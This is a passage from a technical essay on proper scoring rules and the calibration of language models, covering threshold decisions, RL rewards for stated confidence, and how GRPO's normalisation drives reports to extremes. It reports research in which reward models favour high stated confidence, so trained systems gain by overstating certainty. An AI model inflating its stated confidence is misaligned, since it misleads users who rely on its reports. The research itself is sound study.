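The random threshold turns a report into an answer to the yes-or-no question of whether the forecaster would take the bet over the chance $m$. Schervish's theorem shows that every proper score is built from such questions.

The builder who could pay 70 dollars to avoid 100 dollars of damage faces two possible regrets. A needless cover wastes 70 dollars, and a missing one costs 30 dollars more than covering would have. In general, let a needless precaution cost $\tau$ and a missing one $1-\tau$, so that the precaution is worth taking when the probability of rain is above $\tau$. Now let someone follow the report $r$ in every such decision, with $\tau$ running from 0 to 1. If it stays dry, they take needless precautions at every threshold below $r$. If it rains, they lack a precaution at every threshold above $r$. Giving every threshold a weight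 of 2, the total losses are

$$2\int_0^r \tau\,d\tau = r^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2\int_r^1 (1-\tau)\,d\tau=(1-r)^2,$$

which are the two Brier penalties. With the weight $1/(\tau(1-\tau))$ in place of 2, the same integrals give $-\ln(1-r)$ and $-\ln r$, the log loss. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) checked this numerically for forecasts made by averaging others. Computed from bets or from threshold decisions, the average forecast's shortfall in log score came to 0.0891 bits per round.

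A single threshold $\tau$ gives a score that is proper but not strictly proper (*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, 2023), because every report on the same side of $\tau$ leads to the same action. Spreading weight over all thresholds makes the score strictly proper. Conversely, by Schervish's theorem, every proper rule for a yes-or-no event can be written as a weighted combination of single-threshold scores. The exact statement depends on how the rule behaves at jumps. According to *A simple integral representation of single-event scoring rules* (2026), Schervish's single integral covers left-continuous rules, and he used a sum of integrals for the rest.

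The payer can set the weights by choosing the distribution of $m$. If $m$ has density $f$, the slope of the forecaster's chance of winning is $(p-r)f(r)$, so $f$ plays the same role as $h$ in the general form of a proper rule. Healy suggests that drawing more often from the region where forecasters are likely to switch would strengthen a weak incentive, though such a draw would be harder to explain. The log score's weights add up to infinity, so no random draw over the full range can reproduce them.

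Some rewards for language models now use this construction. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) starts from a quiz that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and $-t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer, so answering has the higher expected score when confidence is above the threshold $t$. Averaging over $t$ gives a reward for stated confidence. The paper proves that, apart from fixed offsets, the rewards built this way are exactly those that a system can't increase by misstating its confidence. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also averages over thresholds, and gets a Brier-type reward when every threshold is equally likely.

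### Treating each question as if it stood alone

A forecaster can come to report honestly under the random threshold in two ways. It can combine all the stages into one overall chance of winning and maximise that, as in Karni's analysis, which Sandroni and Shmaya describe as assuming only probabilistic sophistication and dominance. Or it can treat each line of the list as if it were the only one. Healy calls this second condition *monotonicity*, meaning that the forecaster never prefers a random payment that is worse on some lines and better on none.

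The second route gets some forecasters who can't reduce two stages to one to report their real beliefs. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.8, and applies the Tversky–Kahneman function separately to the lottery and to the weather, reports 0.93 under the binarized rule. Under the random threshold it reports 0.80, because that gives it the option it prefers on every line. The second route doesn't help the forecaster who treats lotteries and weather differently, valuing a lottery chance $c$ at $\sqrt c$ but averaging over the weather with plain probabilities. With the same belief, it values the bet on rain at 0.8 and a 64% lottery at $\sqrt{0.64}=0.8$, so it reports 0.64.

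Karni and Safra (1987), in *Preference Reversal and the Observability of Preferences by Experimental Methods*, studied the random draw in its original use, which was to find the sure amount of money a gamble is worth to someone. They showed that this design, used in many experiments, reveals that amount only if the person maximises expected utility. Someone who treats the whole procedure as one big gamble may let the other possible prices affect the answer, and only the independence axiom rules that out. Healy concludes more generally that anyone who trusts reduction but doubts expected utility shouldn't trust these lists.

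I don't think the objection seriously weakens the case for matching probabilities when the forecaster has definite beliefs. With a single prize, the big gamble pays either the prize or nothing, so the method works for any forecaster who reduces the gamble to an overall chance of winning and prefers a higher chance to a lower one.

The objection is stronger when the forecaster dislikes unknown chances. Suppose the max-min forecaster with a range of 0.4 to 0.7 gets two lists, one for rain and one for no rain, and a coin toss decides which list counts. If it answers each list separately, it reports 0.4 and 0.3. If it considers them together, it reports 0.5 on both, because its overall chance of winning is then 62.5% whether or not it rains. With 0.4 and 0.3, its chance could be as low as 60.75%. The two reports of 0.5 add up to 1, so the payer can't tell from them that the forecaster dislikes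 unknown chances. *Eliciting ambiguity with mixing bets* (2019) warns about this kind of hedging across bets.

People don't always treat the lines separately. In an experiment by Healy and Alexander Brown, participants reported truthfully when each line had its own screen and the order was random, but not when all the lines were on one screen. Healy still recommends the list for practical reasons. He cites Charles Holt and Angela Smith, who found that reports were closest to the correct probabilities with a list, next closest with the random-threshold description, and furthest under the binarized rule.

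Karni also proposed a "clock" version, in which the known chance rises until the forecaster drops the bet on the event. *Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents* found this version more accurate than stating a number when enough participants were naïve, partly because more of them played the best strategy. Banko-Ferran and colleagues found that a threshold bet was less accurate than an unpaid question, and none of these comparisons overturns that finding.

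### When the prize is worth more if the event happens

The geologist with shares in an oil well misreports under the binarized rule because the prize is worth half as much to him if there is oil. Comparing the event with a known chance doesn't help him. Let the prize be worth $v_1$ if the event happens and $v_0$ if it doesn't. The bet on the event is worth $p\,v_1$. The lottery pays in either case, so it is worth $m\,[p\,v_1+(1-p)v_0]$, and

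$$m=\frac{p\,v_1}{p\,v_1+(1-p)\,v_0}.$$

With $p=0.8$ and $v_1$ half of $v_0$, the matching probability is 0.67, the same as his report under the binarized rule.

Economists call such preferences *state-dependent*, and they needn't involve shares. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) gives the example of a woman whose paralysed husband might recover within a year. Money is worth more to her if he recovers, because they could enjoy it together. Suppose she is indifferent between going uninsured and paying 10,000 dollars for insurance that pays 100,000 if he doesn't recover. If a dollar is worth the same to her either way, she believes he has a 90% chance of recovery. If it is worth three times as much when he recovers, the same indifference implies that she believes the chance is 75%.

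More bets can't settle which combination of probabilities and utilities is right. If we halve the probability of an outcome, double the utility of every payoff under it and adjust the other outcome to match, we predict exactly the same choices. Leonard Savage admitted in a letter that "the problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it".

One partial remedy identifies only the direction of the error. Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, considers a Democrat who has reported a probability that the Democratic candidate will win, and an experimenter who can donate to the campaign. The experimenter offers the Democrat a choice between two coin tosses. The first results in both the prize and the donation or neither, and the second results in exactly one of them. The donation makes a Democratic win slightly more likely, so someone who values the prize more after a win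 than after a loss prefers the first toss. That person has also overstated the probability. Someone who prefers the second toss has understated it, and someone who is indifferent has reported honestly.

The proxy method can elicit the belief itself. Suppose the husband has a 50% chance of getting an experimental drug, and his wife doesn't know whether he got it. Once his health is settled, she no longer cares which treatment he had, so her stake in his recovery doesn't distort bets on the treatment that count only if he recovers, or only if he doesn't. Say she gives the drug a 60% chance if he recovers and 40% if he doesn't. These average to the known 50% only if she thinks recovery has a 50% chance, so she must give him a 40% chance of recovery on the placebo, which is the belief she would have without the trial. The method needs a proxy that she thinks is related to the event but has no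 separate stake in.

### Threshold decisions by language models

A language model may not follow a confidence threshold it is given. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites an experiment by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o, told to use a confidence threshold of only 10%, declined 47% of questions. Nobody knows what the model's confidence should have been, so it is hard to tell whether its probabilities or its decisions were wrong.

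*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark where the correct probability is known. Each problem shows a table of past cases with zero, one, three or five yes-or-no features and an outcome, followed by a new case. The chance of a positive outcome depends only on how many features are present. For each possible count, the table contains 50 cases, and the share with a positive outcome exactly matches the correct probability. The correct probabilities run from 2% to 98% in steps of two points, and each table is shown in five random orders.

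In one prompt, the model is told that the quadratic score will grade its answer and that honesty gives the highest expected score, and it then states a probability. In other prompts, it chooses a positive or negative label under stated costs. The costs of a false positive and a false negative add up to 10 units, split so that the best threshold ranges from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. A model with a belief of 0.64 should choose the positive label at thresholds up to 0.6 and the negative label from 0.7 on. If the model minimises expected cost, its switch point reveals its belief to within a tenth. Khurram Yamin and colleagues, by contrast, try to infer a model's own preferences.

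These decisions involve costs and don't compare the event with a known-chance lottery, so probability weighting doesn't cancel. With Tversky and Kahneman's parameter for losses, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.8 would switch at about 0.72.

The table shows how often the nine decisions had a single switch:

| Model and reasoning setting | No features | One | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
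| GPT-5.5, medium | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, high | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95.5% |
| GPT-5.5, none | 85.3% | 82.0% | 90.2% | 84.1% |
| Llama 4, thinking | 100% | 93.9% | 87.8% | 56.3% |
| Qwen 3.6, none | 71.4% | 58.8% | 45.3% | 44.5% |

Random labels would produce a consistent sequence about 2% of the time, so even Qwen's decisions respond to the costs. But in more than half of the five-feature problems, no single belief explains all of Qwen's decisions.

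### Splitting the loss

Sun and colleagues measure *regret*, the extra expected cost of the model's action compared with the best action, and split it in two. *Belief loss* is the regret the model would have if it acted on its stated probability. The *optimisation residual* is the total regret minus the belief loss. Suppose the correct probability is 0.6, the model states 0.8, and the threshold is 0.7. A false positive then costs 7 and a false negative 3. If the model acted on its stated probability, it would choose the positive label, which has an expected cost of 2.8. The negative label has an expected cost of 1.8, so the belief loss is 1. If the model chooses the negative label anyway, its total regret is zero and the residual is −1. A negative residual means the model acted better than it would have by following its stated probability. Sun and colleagues divide all regrets by the cost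 of the worst possible mistake, which is 7 here.

With zero or one feature, the best models had no regret at any threshold when they reasoned first. With five features, GPT-5.5 on medium reasoning had a regret of 0.021, of which 0.017 was belief loss. Without reasoning, its belief loss was about the same, at 0.015, but its residual rose from 0.005 to 0.019. Part of the belief loss may come from the models reasonably using a different method, since the prompt doesn't specify that only the number of features matters. When Sun and colleagues graded the models against past cases with exactly matching features, average regret fell by 25%.

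A residual can mean that the model acts on a different probability from the one it states, or that it can't work out which action is better. To distinguish these, Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 its own stated probabilities and asked only for the action. With medium reasoning, agreement between probability and action rose from 98.4% to 100%, so the few earlier mismatches probably came from using a different probability. Without reasoning, agreement rose only from 87.0% to 87.7%, which suggests that the model had trouble choosing the action, unless it ignored the probability it was given.

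### Training the probability, the decision or both

Sun and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning on this task and two others: forecasting hail around Denver, and judging from clinical notes whether a patient has a respiratory infection. Simulated data again supplied the correct probabilities. They compared four kinds of training:

- *Beliefs only* rewards a stated probability $r$ with $1-(r-p^*)^2$, where $p^*$ is the correct probability.
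- *Decisions only* rewards low regret, with no feedback on probabilities.
- *Mixed* uses half the examples for each.
- *Sequential* rewards an accurate probability, then rewards a decision that fits it later in the same conversation.

The belief reward compares the model's report with the correct probability rather than an outcome, so the model faces no gamble and its attitude to risk can't distort the report. The reward is therefore a clean test of whether accurate reports lead to good decisions. The table shows changes from the untrained model, and negative numbers are improvements. "Separate" means the model decided in a new conversation, and "together" means it could still see its stated probability. The 95% intervals range from ±0.006 to ±0.025.

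| Task | Training | Belief loss | Residual, separate | Total regret, separate | Total regret, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Beliefs only | −0.045 | +0.014 | −0.031 | −0.046 |
| | Decisions only | −0.013 | −0.002 | −0.015 | −0.010 |
| | Mixed | −0.048 | +0.006 | −0.042 | −0.042 |
| | Sequential | −0.046 | +0.005 | −0.041 | −0.046 |
| Hail | Beliefs only | −0.125 | +0.101 | −0.024 | −0.111 |
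| | Decisions only | −0.020 | −0.165 | −0.184 | −0.032 |
| | Mixed | −0.136 | −0.023 | −0.159 | −0.123 |
| | Sequential | −0.136 | +0.128 | −0.008 | −0.122 |
| Clinical | Beliefs only | −0.079 | +0.054 | −0.025 | −0.037 |
| | Decisions only | −0.035 | −0.145 | −0.180 | −0.073 |
| | Mixed | −0.069 | −0.084 | −0.153 | −0.089 |
| | Sequential | −0.076 | +0.034 | −0.042 | −0.114 |

Training on beliefs alone did not reliably improve decisions. On the hail task, it reduced belief loss by 0.125 but regret by only 0.024 when the model decided separately, and the model's actions matched its stated probabilities 16 percentage points less often than before. The model had learned to state better probabilities without using them to make decisions. Showing the model its stated probability when it decided recovered most of the benefit for hail, but much less for the clinical notes.

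Training on decisions alone had the opposite effect. It cut regret on the hail task by 0.184 but hardly improved the stated probabilities, and actions matched those probabilities 12 points less often. Sun and colleagues suspect that the model learned a shortcut from evidence to action that bypasses any probability it could state. The clinical gains carried over to problems with a third option, to defer, so the model had not just memorized the nine cost tables. Only mixed training substantially cut regret on both the hail and clinical tasks in both formats.

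A replication with Llama-3.1-8B strengthens the case against relying on belief training. On the synthetic and clinical tasks, belief loss fell but regret in separate decisions did not change detectably. On the hail task, regret rose by 0.042 even when the stated probability was visible. Sun and colleagues also list a rise of 0.228 for separate decisions, but that row probably contains an error. Its belief loss fell by 0.466, compared with 0.053 in the other format, although both formats use the same belief prompt.

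## Language models trained on log loss, before and after reward training

Qwen3-8B, like any other chat model, learns to predict text before it undergoes any reward training. The training program splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the program computes the log loss from the probability assigned to the token that came next. Engineers call a model with only this training a *base* or *pretrained* model. The log score is strictly proper, and here its guarantee doesn't depend on the forecaster's goals.

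### Why log loss needs no preferences

Suppose a context appears 1,000 times in the training text, followed by "yes" 700 times and by "no" 300 times. If the model gives "yes" a probability of $r$ and "no" the rest, its average loss is

$$L(r) = -0.7\ln r - 0.3\ln(1-r).$$

The slope is $(r-0.7)/(r(1-r))$, which is zero only at $r=0.7$. The average loss is 0.611 there, 0.693 at $r=0.5$ and 0.765 at $r=0.9$.

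The program adjusts the log odds of "yes" in small steps until its probability of "yes", $r$, approaches 0.7. Each "yes" in the text raises the log odds in proportion to $1-r$, and each "no" lowers them in proportion to $r$. With 700 "yes" and 300 "no", the increases at $r=0.8$ total $700\times0.2=140$ and the decreases total $300\times0.8=240$, so the probability falls. At $r=0.7$ both total 210, and the probability stops changing.

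Unlike the risk-averse analyst and the students in Pittsburgh, the model doesn't choose among gambles. The program computes the average loss as 0.7 times one loss plus 0.3 times the other, which is linear in the frequencies. Any preference the model might have for a steady loss over a variable one doesn't affect which probability is best. Only a change in the program's calculation would affect that. For example, if the program raised $e$ to the power of each loss before averaging, the best probability would be 0.60.

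The same reasoning covers any classifier whose designers know the right labels. In *Narrow Decision Models*, Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) describe a model for routing court documents and apply a proper score directly to its probabilities. They note that this has the same optimum as a reinforcement learning reward, without the extra variance.

### What the guarantee requires

A real model gets close to the true distribution only if it has enough data and capacity, and if the questions it is asked resemble its training text. Most long contexts appear once in that text, so the model has to generalise from similar ones. Its probabilities also describe which text is likely, so if most writers repeat a myth, a well-trained model gives the myth a high probability.

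The guarantee covers only the probabilities the model assigns to tokens. When a user asks for a percentage and a base model writes "90", that number reflects how often "90" follows such a question in the training text. Ordinary log-loss training doesn't check whether answers with a stated confidence of 90% are right 90% of the time.

A model can be calibrated without being perfect. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model's confidence in the answer it rates most probable is calibrated exactly when no simple remapping of that confidence would lower its loss. Suppose a model gives the more probable of two answers a probability of 0.7 but is right on only 60% of such questions. Lowering the 0.7 to 0.6 would cut its loss by about 0.02 per question. To conclude that trained models are calibrated, one must also assume that training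 makes every such easy improvement, and this assumption has partial theoretical support.

A model can use the improvement only if it can also predict which answer it will give before it starts writing. This suggests that step-by-step reasoning could break calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this by sampling 50 answers to each question, grouping them by meaning and treating the largest group's share as the model's confidence. In over 650 experiments, base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, whatever their size. Base models that reasoned first about school mathematics problems were underconfident, because their most common answer was almost always right but many samples disagreed with it.

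### The first measurements

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic's pretrained models, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions. When the prompt listed lettered options, the largest models' probabilities for the letters closely matched how often those answers were correct, even on questions built around common misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt.

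Calibration depended heavily on the question format. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. When asked whether a proposed answer was true or false, the 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated except at probabilities near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. It did worse at judging its own answers unless given examples first.

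Developers turn a base model into an assistant by *post-training* it. They usually start with supervised fine-tuning on example answers, which still uses log loss, and then reward answers that people prefer. Kadavath and colleagues found that their models looked badly miscalibrated after this reward training, but that dividing all the log probabilities by 2.5 and rescaling the resulting probabilities to sum to 1 largely fixed the problem on three tests. This adjustment is called raising the *temperature*. With two options, it turns a probability of 0.99 into 0.86.

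OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the contrast in calibration between pretrained and post-trained models well known. It compared the probability the model assigned to each answer letter with how often that letter was right, using part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The pretrained model was "highly calibrated", and post-training significantly reduced its calibration. Still, the two versions were equally accurate on average on the multiple-choice parts of a wider set of exams.

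### How rewards change the probabilities

Suppose the model is rewarded with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one on the question where "yes" is right 70% of the time. If it says "yes" with probability $r$, its average reward is $0.7r + 0.3(1-r) = 0.3+0.4r$, which is highest at $r=1$. Log loss trained the model to match the 70% frequency, but this reward trains it to always give the more likely answer. The probability it assigns to the token "yes" is now how often it says "yes", rather than a forecast of how often "yes" is right, even though nothing is wrong with its preferences or knowledge.

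Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, equal to a constant $\beta$ times the relative entropy between the new probabilities and the old ones. If the starting model says "yes" 70% of the time, the best odds are then

$$\frac{r}{1-r} = \frac{0.7}{0.3}\;e^{0.4/\beta}.$$

The model outputs "yes" with probability 0.78 at $\beta=1$, 0.89 at $\beta=1/3$, and 0.99 at $\beta=0.1$, so a stronger penalty (larger $\beta$) keeps the probability closer to the original forecast.

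The formula also suggests why a single temperature could correct calibration on several tests. At $\beta=1/3$, reward training moves a probability of 0.7 to 0.89 and one of 0.9 to 0.99. A temperature of 2.5 moves them back to 0.69 and 0.86, close to their original values. This is only an illustration, since Kadavath's models learned from human preferences rather than from rewards for correct answers.

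Human preferences add a separate distortion. In the usual method, people choose between pairs of answers and a *reward model* learns to predict their choices. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) attached random confidence scores to answers and had reward models score them. The models consistently gave the same answer a higher score when its stated confidence was 7 to 10 out of 10 than when it was 0 to 3, even if people had rejected that answer. A system trained on such a reward earns more by stating high confidence, whether or not it is right. The drift penalty limits how far the stated confidence moves but doesn't tie it to accuracy.

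Leng and colleagues also found that, on a test of common sense, models' stated confidence varied fairly widely before preference training and clustered near the top of the scale after it. Calibration error changed less consistently. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that answered directly, it fell on four of six tests after training with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Accuracy rose on all four, which by itself improves the calibration of a model that always states high confidence.

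One repair retrained the reward model to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones, which cut the error on the common-sense test from 0.173 to 0.121. A second repair adjusted the reward according to whether the answer had scored better than average, and cut the error to 0.046. But that adjustment is linear in the stated confidence, so it is not a proper scoring rule, and in theory the best confidence to state is always 0 or 1.

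### Token probabilities in newer models

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared base and post-trained versions of six open models on MMLU. They read the token probabilities for the four options, and separately asked the models for their percentage confidence in each option in turn. The table gives the expected calibration error, with the post-trained models used in their normal chat format.

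| Model | Tokens, base | Tokens, post-trained | Stated, base | Stated, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.167 | 0.348 | 0.513 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.109 | 0.173 | 0.414 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.242 | 0.454 | 0.654 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.137 | 0.404 | 0.676 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.421 | 0.456 | 0.713 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.245 | 0.521 | 0.677 |

The token columns show the same pattern as GPT-4. On average, post-training and the chat format together raised the error by 0.158, while accuracy also rose. The stated percentages were poor even in the base models, so reward training can't fully explain them. The errors in the last column are large partly because the model also had to judge wrong options. For example, a model that stated 95% for all four options would have an error of 0.70.

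These post-trained models went through several kinds of training, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of rewards. Nakkiran and colleagues come closer to isolating it by comparing three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were trained with a proper loss. The third version was further trained with DPO, which learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers and doesn't use a proper loss. It was less well calibrated than the other two.

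### What current models state

Stated confidence has been easier to study in commercial models because it needs only a prompt. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to state their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100 after each answer, on tests of knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. The three most frequent numbers made up 78% to 92% of each model's reports. GPT-5.2 stated 95 on 42% of questions and was right on 85% of those. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. The two models' overall calibration errors were 0.08 and 0.15, respectively.

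Rounding does little harm. Under the Brier score, reporting 0.95 for a belief of 0.93 raises the expected penalty by only 0.0004. Giving the same number to answers with very different chances of being right does more harm. For every model tested, confidence reported on a scale from 0 to 20 separated right answers from wrong ones better than confidence reported on the usual scale. When the scale ran from 60 to 100, the models' reports still clustered near the top, which suggests that they partly reflect which numbers the models tend to use.

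Models are not always overconfident. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave models 102 chart-reading questions. Fable 5 answered 97.1% correctly but stated an average confidence of 89.3%, so it was underconfident. GPT-5.6-sol also answered 97.1% correctly and stated 97.9%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 84.3% correctly and stated 97.8%. In a harder test, which placed the evidence among irrelevant documents, accuracy across six models ranged from 67.5% to 80.5%, and Sánchez reports that stated confidence was the same for right and wrong answers. This small company study had only 41 document questions, and an audit found that some of its conclusions depended on the automatic grader. Still, a model that always states about 90% confidence will appear underconfident on an easy test and overconfident on a hard one.

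The wording of the request also affects the confidence a model states. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of uncertain cases when it answered in words, 27% when it could abstain, and 80% when it gave a number. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models state higher confidence in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. The average difference was 18 percentage points for the open models and 11 for GPT-5.2.

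Researchers disagree about whether token probabilities or stated confidence is more reliable. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites evidence that token probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones better than an untrained model's stated confidence does. But an earlier study by Tian and colleagues found that stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities in post-trained models. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that which one performs better can depend on the method of comparison, even when the answers are identical.

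### Lost knowledge or a changed report

Worse calibration after reward training could mean that training damaged what the model had learned about its own chances of being right. In one version of this view, called *preference collapse* (a term Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues take from Xiao and colleagues), optimising for preferred answers makes the model ignore alternatives that might be correct. If two questions with different chances of a right answer end up with the same probability, changing the temperature cannot separate them again.

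Alternatively, training may change what the model reports without removing the information inside it. The temperature adjustment supports this for token probabilities, because a single adjustment could not have restored calibration on three tests if training had scrambled the order of the probabilities. GPT-4's unchanged exam accuracy is also consistent with this, though a model can keep its answers and still lose information about how reliable they are.

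More direct evidence comes from *probes*, small classifiers that predict from a model's internal activations whether its answer is right. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) examined a forecasting model that was right 70% of the time when it stated 0.93 and 44% of the time when it stated 0.75. Its stated probabilities had a calibration error of 0.093, compared with 0.044 for a probe. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), probes did better than stated confidence in all three subject areas, and calibration often worsened in the final layers, just before the output. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) found a similar gap in reasoning models on factual questions, but argues that the fault "runs deeper than a mis-set scale", so stretching or shrinking the stated numbers would not be enough to fix it.

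Training results support the same conclusion. Lin, Hilton and Evans taught GPT-3 to express calibrated confidence in words, and found that its calibration on new questions depended on representations of uncertainty from pretraining. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) also concludes that calibration training sharpens a signal the pretrained model already has.

Probes have an unfair advantage in these comparisons because researchers fit them to right and wrong answers but don't usually fit the model's stated numbers in the same way. When *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared several signals, the raw calibration errors were 0.141 and 0.125 for two probes and 0.130 for a frequency measure taken from the model's outputs. After recalibration, the output-based signals generally had lower errors than the probes. Probing a finished model also can't show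 how much information reward training removed. The evidence suggests that reward training changed the model's reports rather than destroying most of the underlying information, but it doesn't rule out some loss.

A successful probe doesn't reveal a belief either, if a belief is the probability a system acts on, because a model can contain information that it doesn't act on. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) describes models whose internal state clearly showed that a calculation was running on corrupted input. Their stated confidence tracked only whether the final answer looked plausible, and the layers that produced the answer didn't reliably use this information either.

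## A training algorithm that turned a proper score into overconfidence

Rewarding a model only for right answers pushes its token probabilities towards 0 and 1. An obvious fix is to have the model state a probability and to reward that number with a proper score. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, tried this with the log score and three training algorithms. PPO and RLOO produced well-calibrated models, but GRPO produced models that gave probabilities near 0 or 1 for events whose real probability was sometimes close to 50%. Bereket and Leskovec traced the fault to a single division in the step that turns rewards into updates.

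### How the three algorithms use a reward

A language model samples its answers, so the same prompt can produce a report of 0.6 on one attempt and 0.8 on the next. *Policy-gradient* training makes each sampled answer more or less likely in proportion to its *advantage*, which is how much better it scored than the average answer to the same prompt. If an answer $o$ to a prompt $q$ earns a reward $R$, the program changes the model's parameters in the direction

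$$(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o\mid q).$$

Here $\pi_\theta(o\mid q)$ is the probability the model gives to that answer, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta$ points in the direction that raises its log fastest. The baseline $b$ is an estimate of the average reward. Subtracting it makes the updates less noisy and doesn't change their average as long as $b$ doesn't depend on the sampled answer.

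| Algorithm | Estimated advantage of an answer |
|---|---|
| PPO | Its reward, minus the reward that a second trained model predicts |
| RLOO | Its reward, minus the average reward of the other answers in its group |
| GRPO | Its reward, minus the average reward of the whole group, divided by the group's standard deviation |

RLOO and GRPO sample a group of $G$ answers to each prompt and compare each answer's reward with an average over the group, which avoids training a second model. GRPO, unlike RLOO, includes the answer's own reward in that average. This multiplies the expected advantage by $(G-1)/G$, which is harmless because it applies to every answer equally. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that GRPO without its division by the standard deviation gives exactly RLOO's estimate times a constant. The division is therefore the only difference between the two estimates that can change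 what the model learns.

### Twenty categories and ninety-nine tokens

Bereket and Leskovec started with a model too simple for language to affect the results. They simulated 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, drew a true rate of "yes" for each category at random between 0 and 1, and drew the answers at those rates. The model was a table that learned, for each category, how often to output each of 99 tokens for the probabilities 0.01 to 0.99. Its reward was the log of the probability its output assigned to the actual answer.

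The model's reports settled near the true rates when it was trained with PPO, with RLOO, or with GRPO without the division. After training with ordinary GRPO, it reported 0.99 for every category with a true rate above one half and 0.01 for every category with a lower rate.

The second experiment used a real language model, Qwen3-4B, and results from a laboratory screen that used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to turn down about 2,000 genes in human cells, one at a time. Each prompt named one of these genes and described a pattern of gene activity by 15 marker genes. The model had to state the probability, as a percentage from 1 to 99, that turning down the gene would strongly affect the pattern. Half of the examples were positive, and the test used genes absent from training. Each prompt has one recorded answer, so the relevant probability is the share of positive answers among prompts that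 the model can't tell apart.

| Measure and experiment | GRPO | GRPO without the division | RLOO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, synthetic | 0.239 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| ECE, CRISPR | 0.292 | 0.036 | 0.040 | 0.038 |
| AUROC, synthetic | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| AUROC, CRISPR | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Accuracy, synthetic | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy, CRISPR | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

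AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" case has a higher reported probability than a randomly chosen "no" case, with ties counting as half. Accuracy here is how often the model's reported probability falls on the correct side of 0.5.

Accuracy hardly changed, so testing accuracy alone would not have revealed the overconfidence, because a report of 0.99 and an honest report of 0.6 both count as "yes". If every report is 0.99 or 0.01, the calibration error is 0.99 minus the accuracy. For the synthetic data that is $0.99-0.751=0.239$, which matches the measured error. For the CRISPR data it would be about 0.32, so the measured error there implies that Qwen3-4B's reports had moved most of the way to those extremes.

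Bereket and Leskovec also ruled out *clipping* as the cause of GRPO's overconfidence. Clipping, a technique from PPO that all three algorithms can use, limits how much repeated updates on the same answers can change the model, but it makes the updates slightly biased. In the synthetic experiment, they trained with no clipping, ordinary clipping and very severe clipping. GRPO's calibration error was 0.239 each time, and no other algorithm's rose above 0.008.

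The CRISPR figure for GRPO comes from late in training. The model's average reward on validation data began to fall early in that run, but Bereket and Leskovec continued training to see what probabilities the model would end up reporting. For the other algorithms, they used the checkpoint with the best validation reward, which was equally late. An engineer who tracked the log score as well as accuracy would have noticed the problem and could have stopped sooner.

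### Why the division favours extreme reports

Suppose a question resolves "yes" 70% of the time and a group contains two reports, 0.7 and 0.9. The reward is one minus the Brier score.

| | If "yes" | If "no" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for reporting 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| Reward for reporting 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Advantage of 0.9 without the division | +0.04 | −0.16 | −0.02 |
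| Advantage of 0.9 with the division | +1 | −1 | +0.40 |

Both reports are scored against the same outcome. The report of 0.9 scores slightly better when the answer is "yes" and worse by four times as much when it is "no", so its average score is worse. Dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the size of these differences and leaves only which report scored better. Since 0.9 scores better 70% of the time, GRPO makes it more likely. A report of 0.99 would score better than 0.9 just as often.

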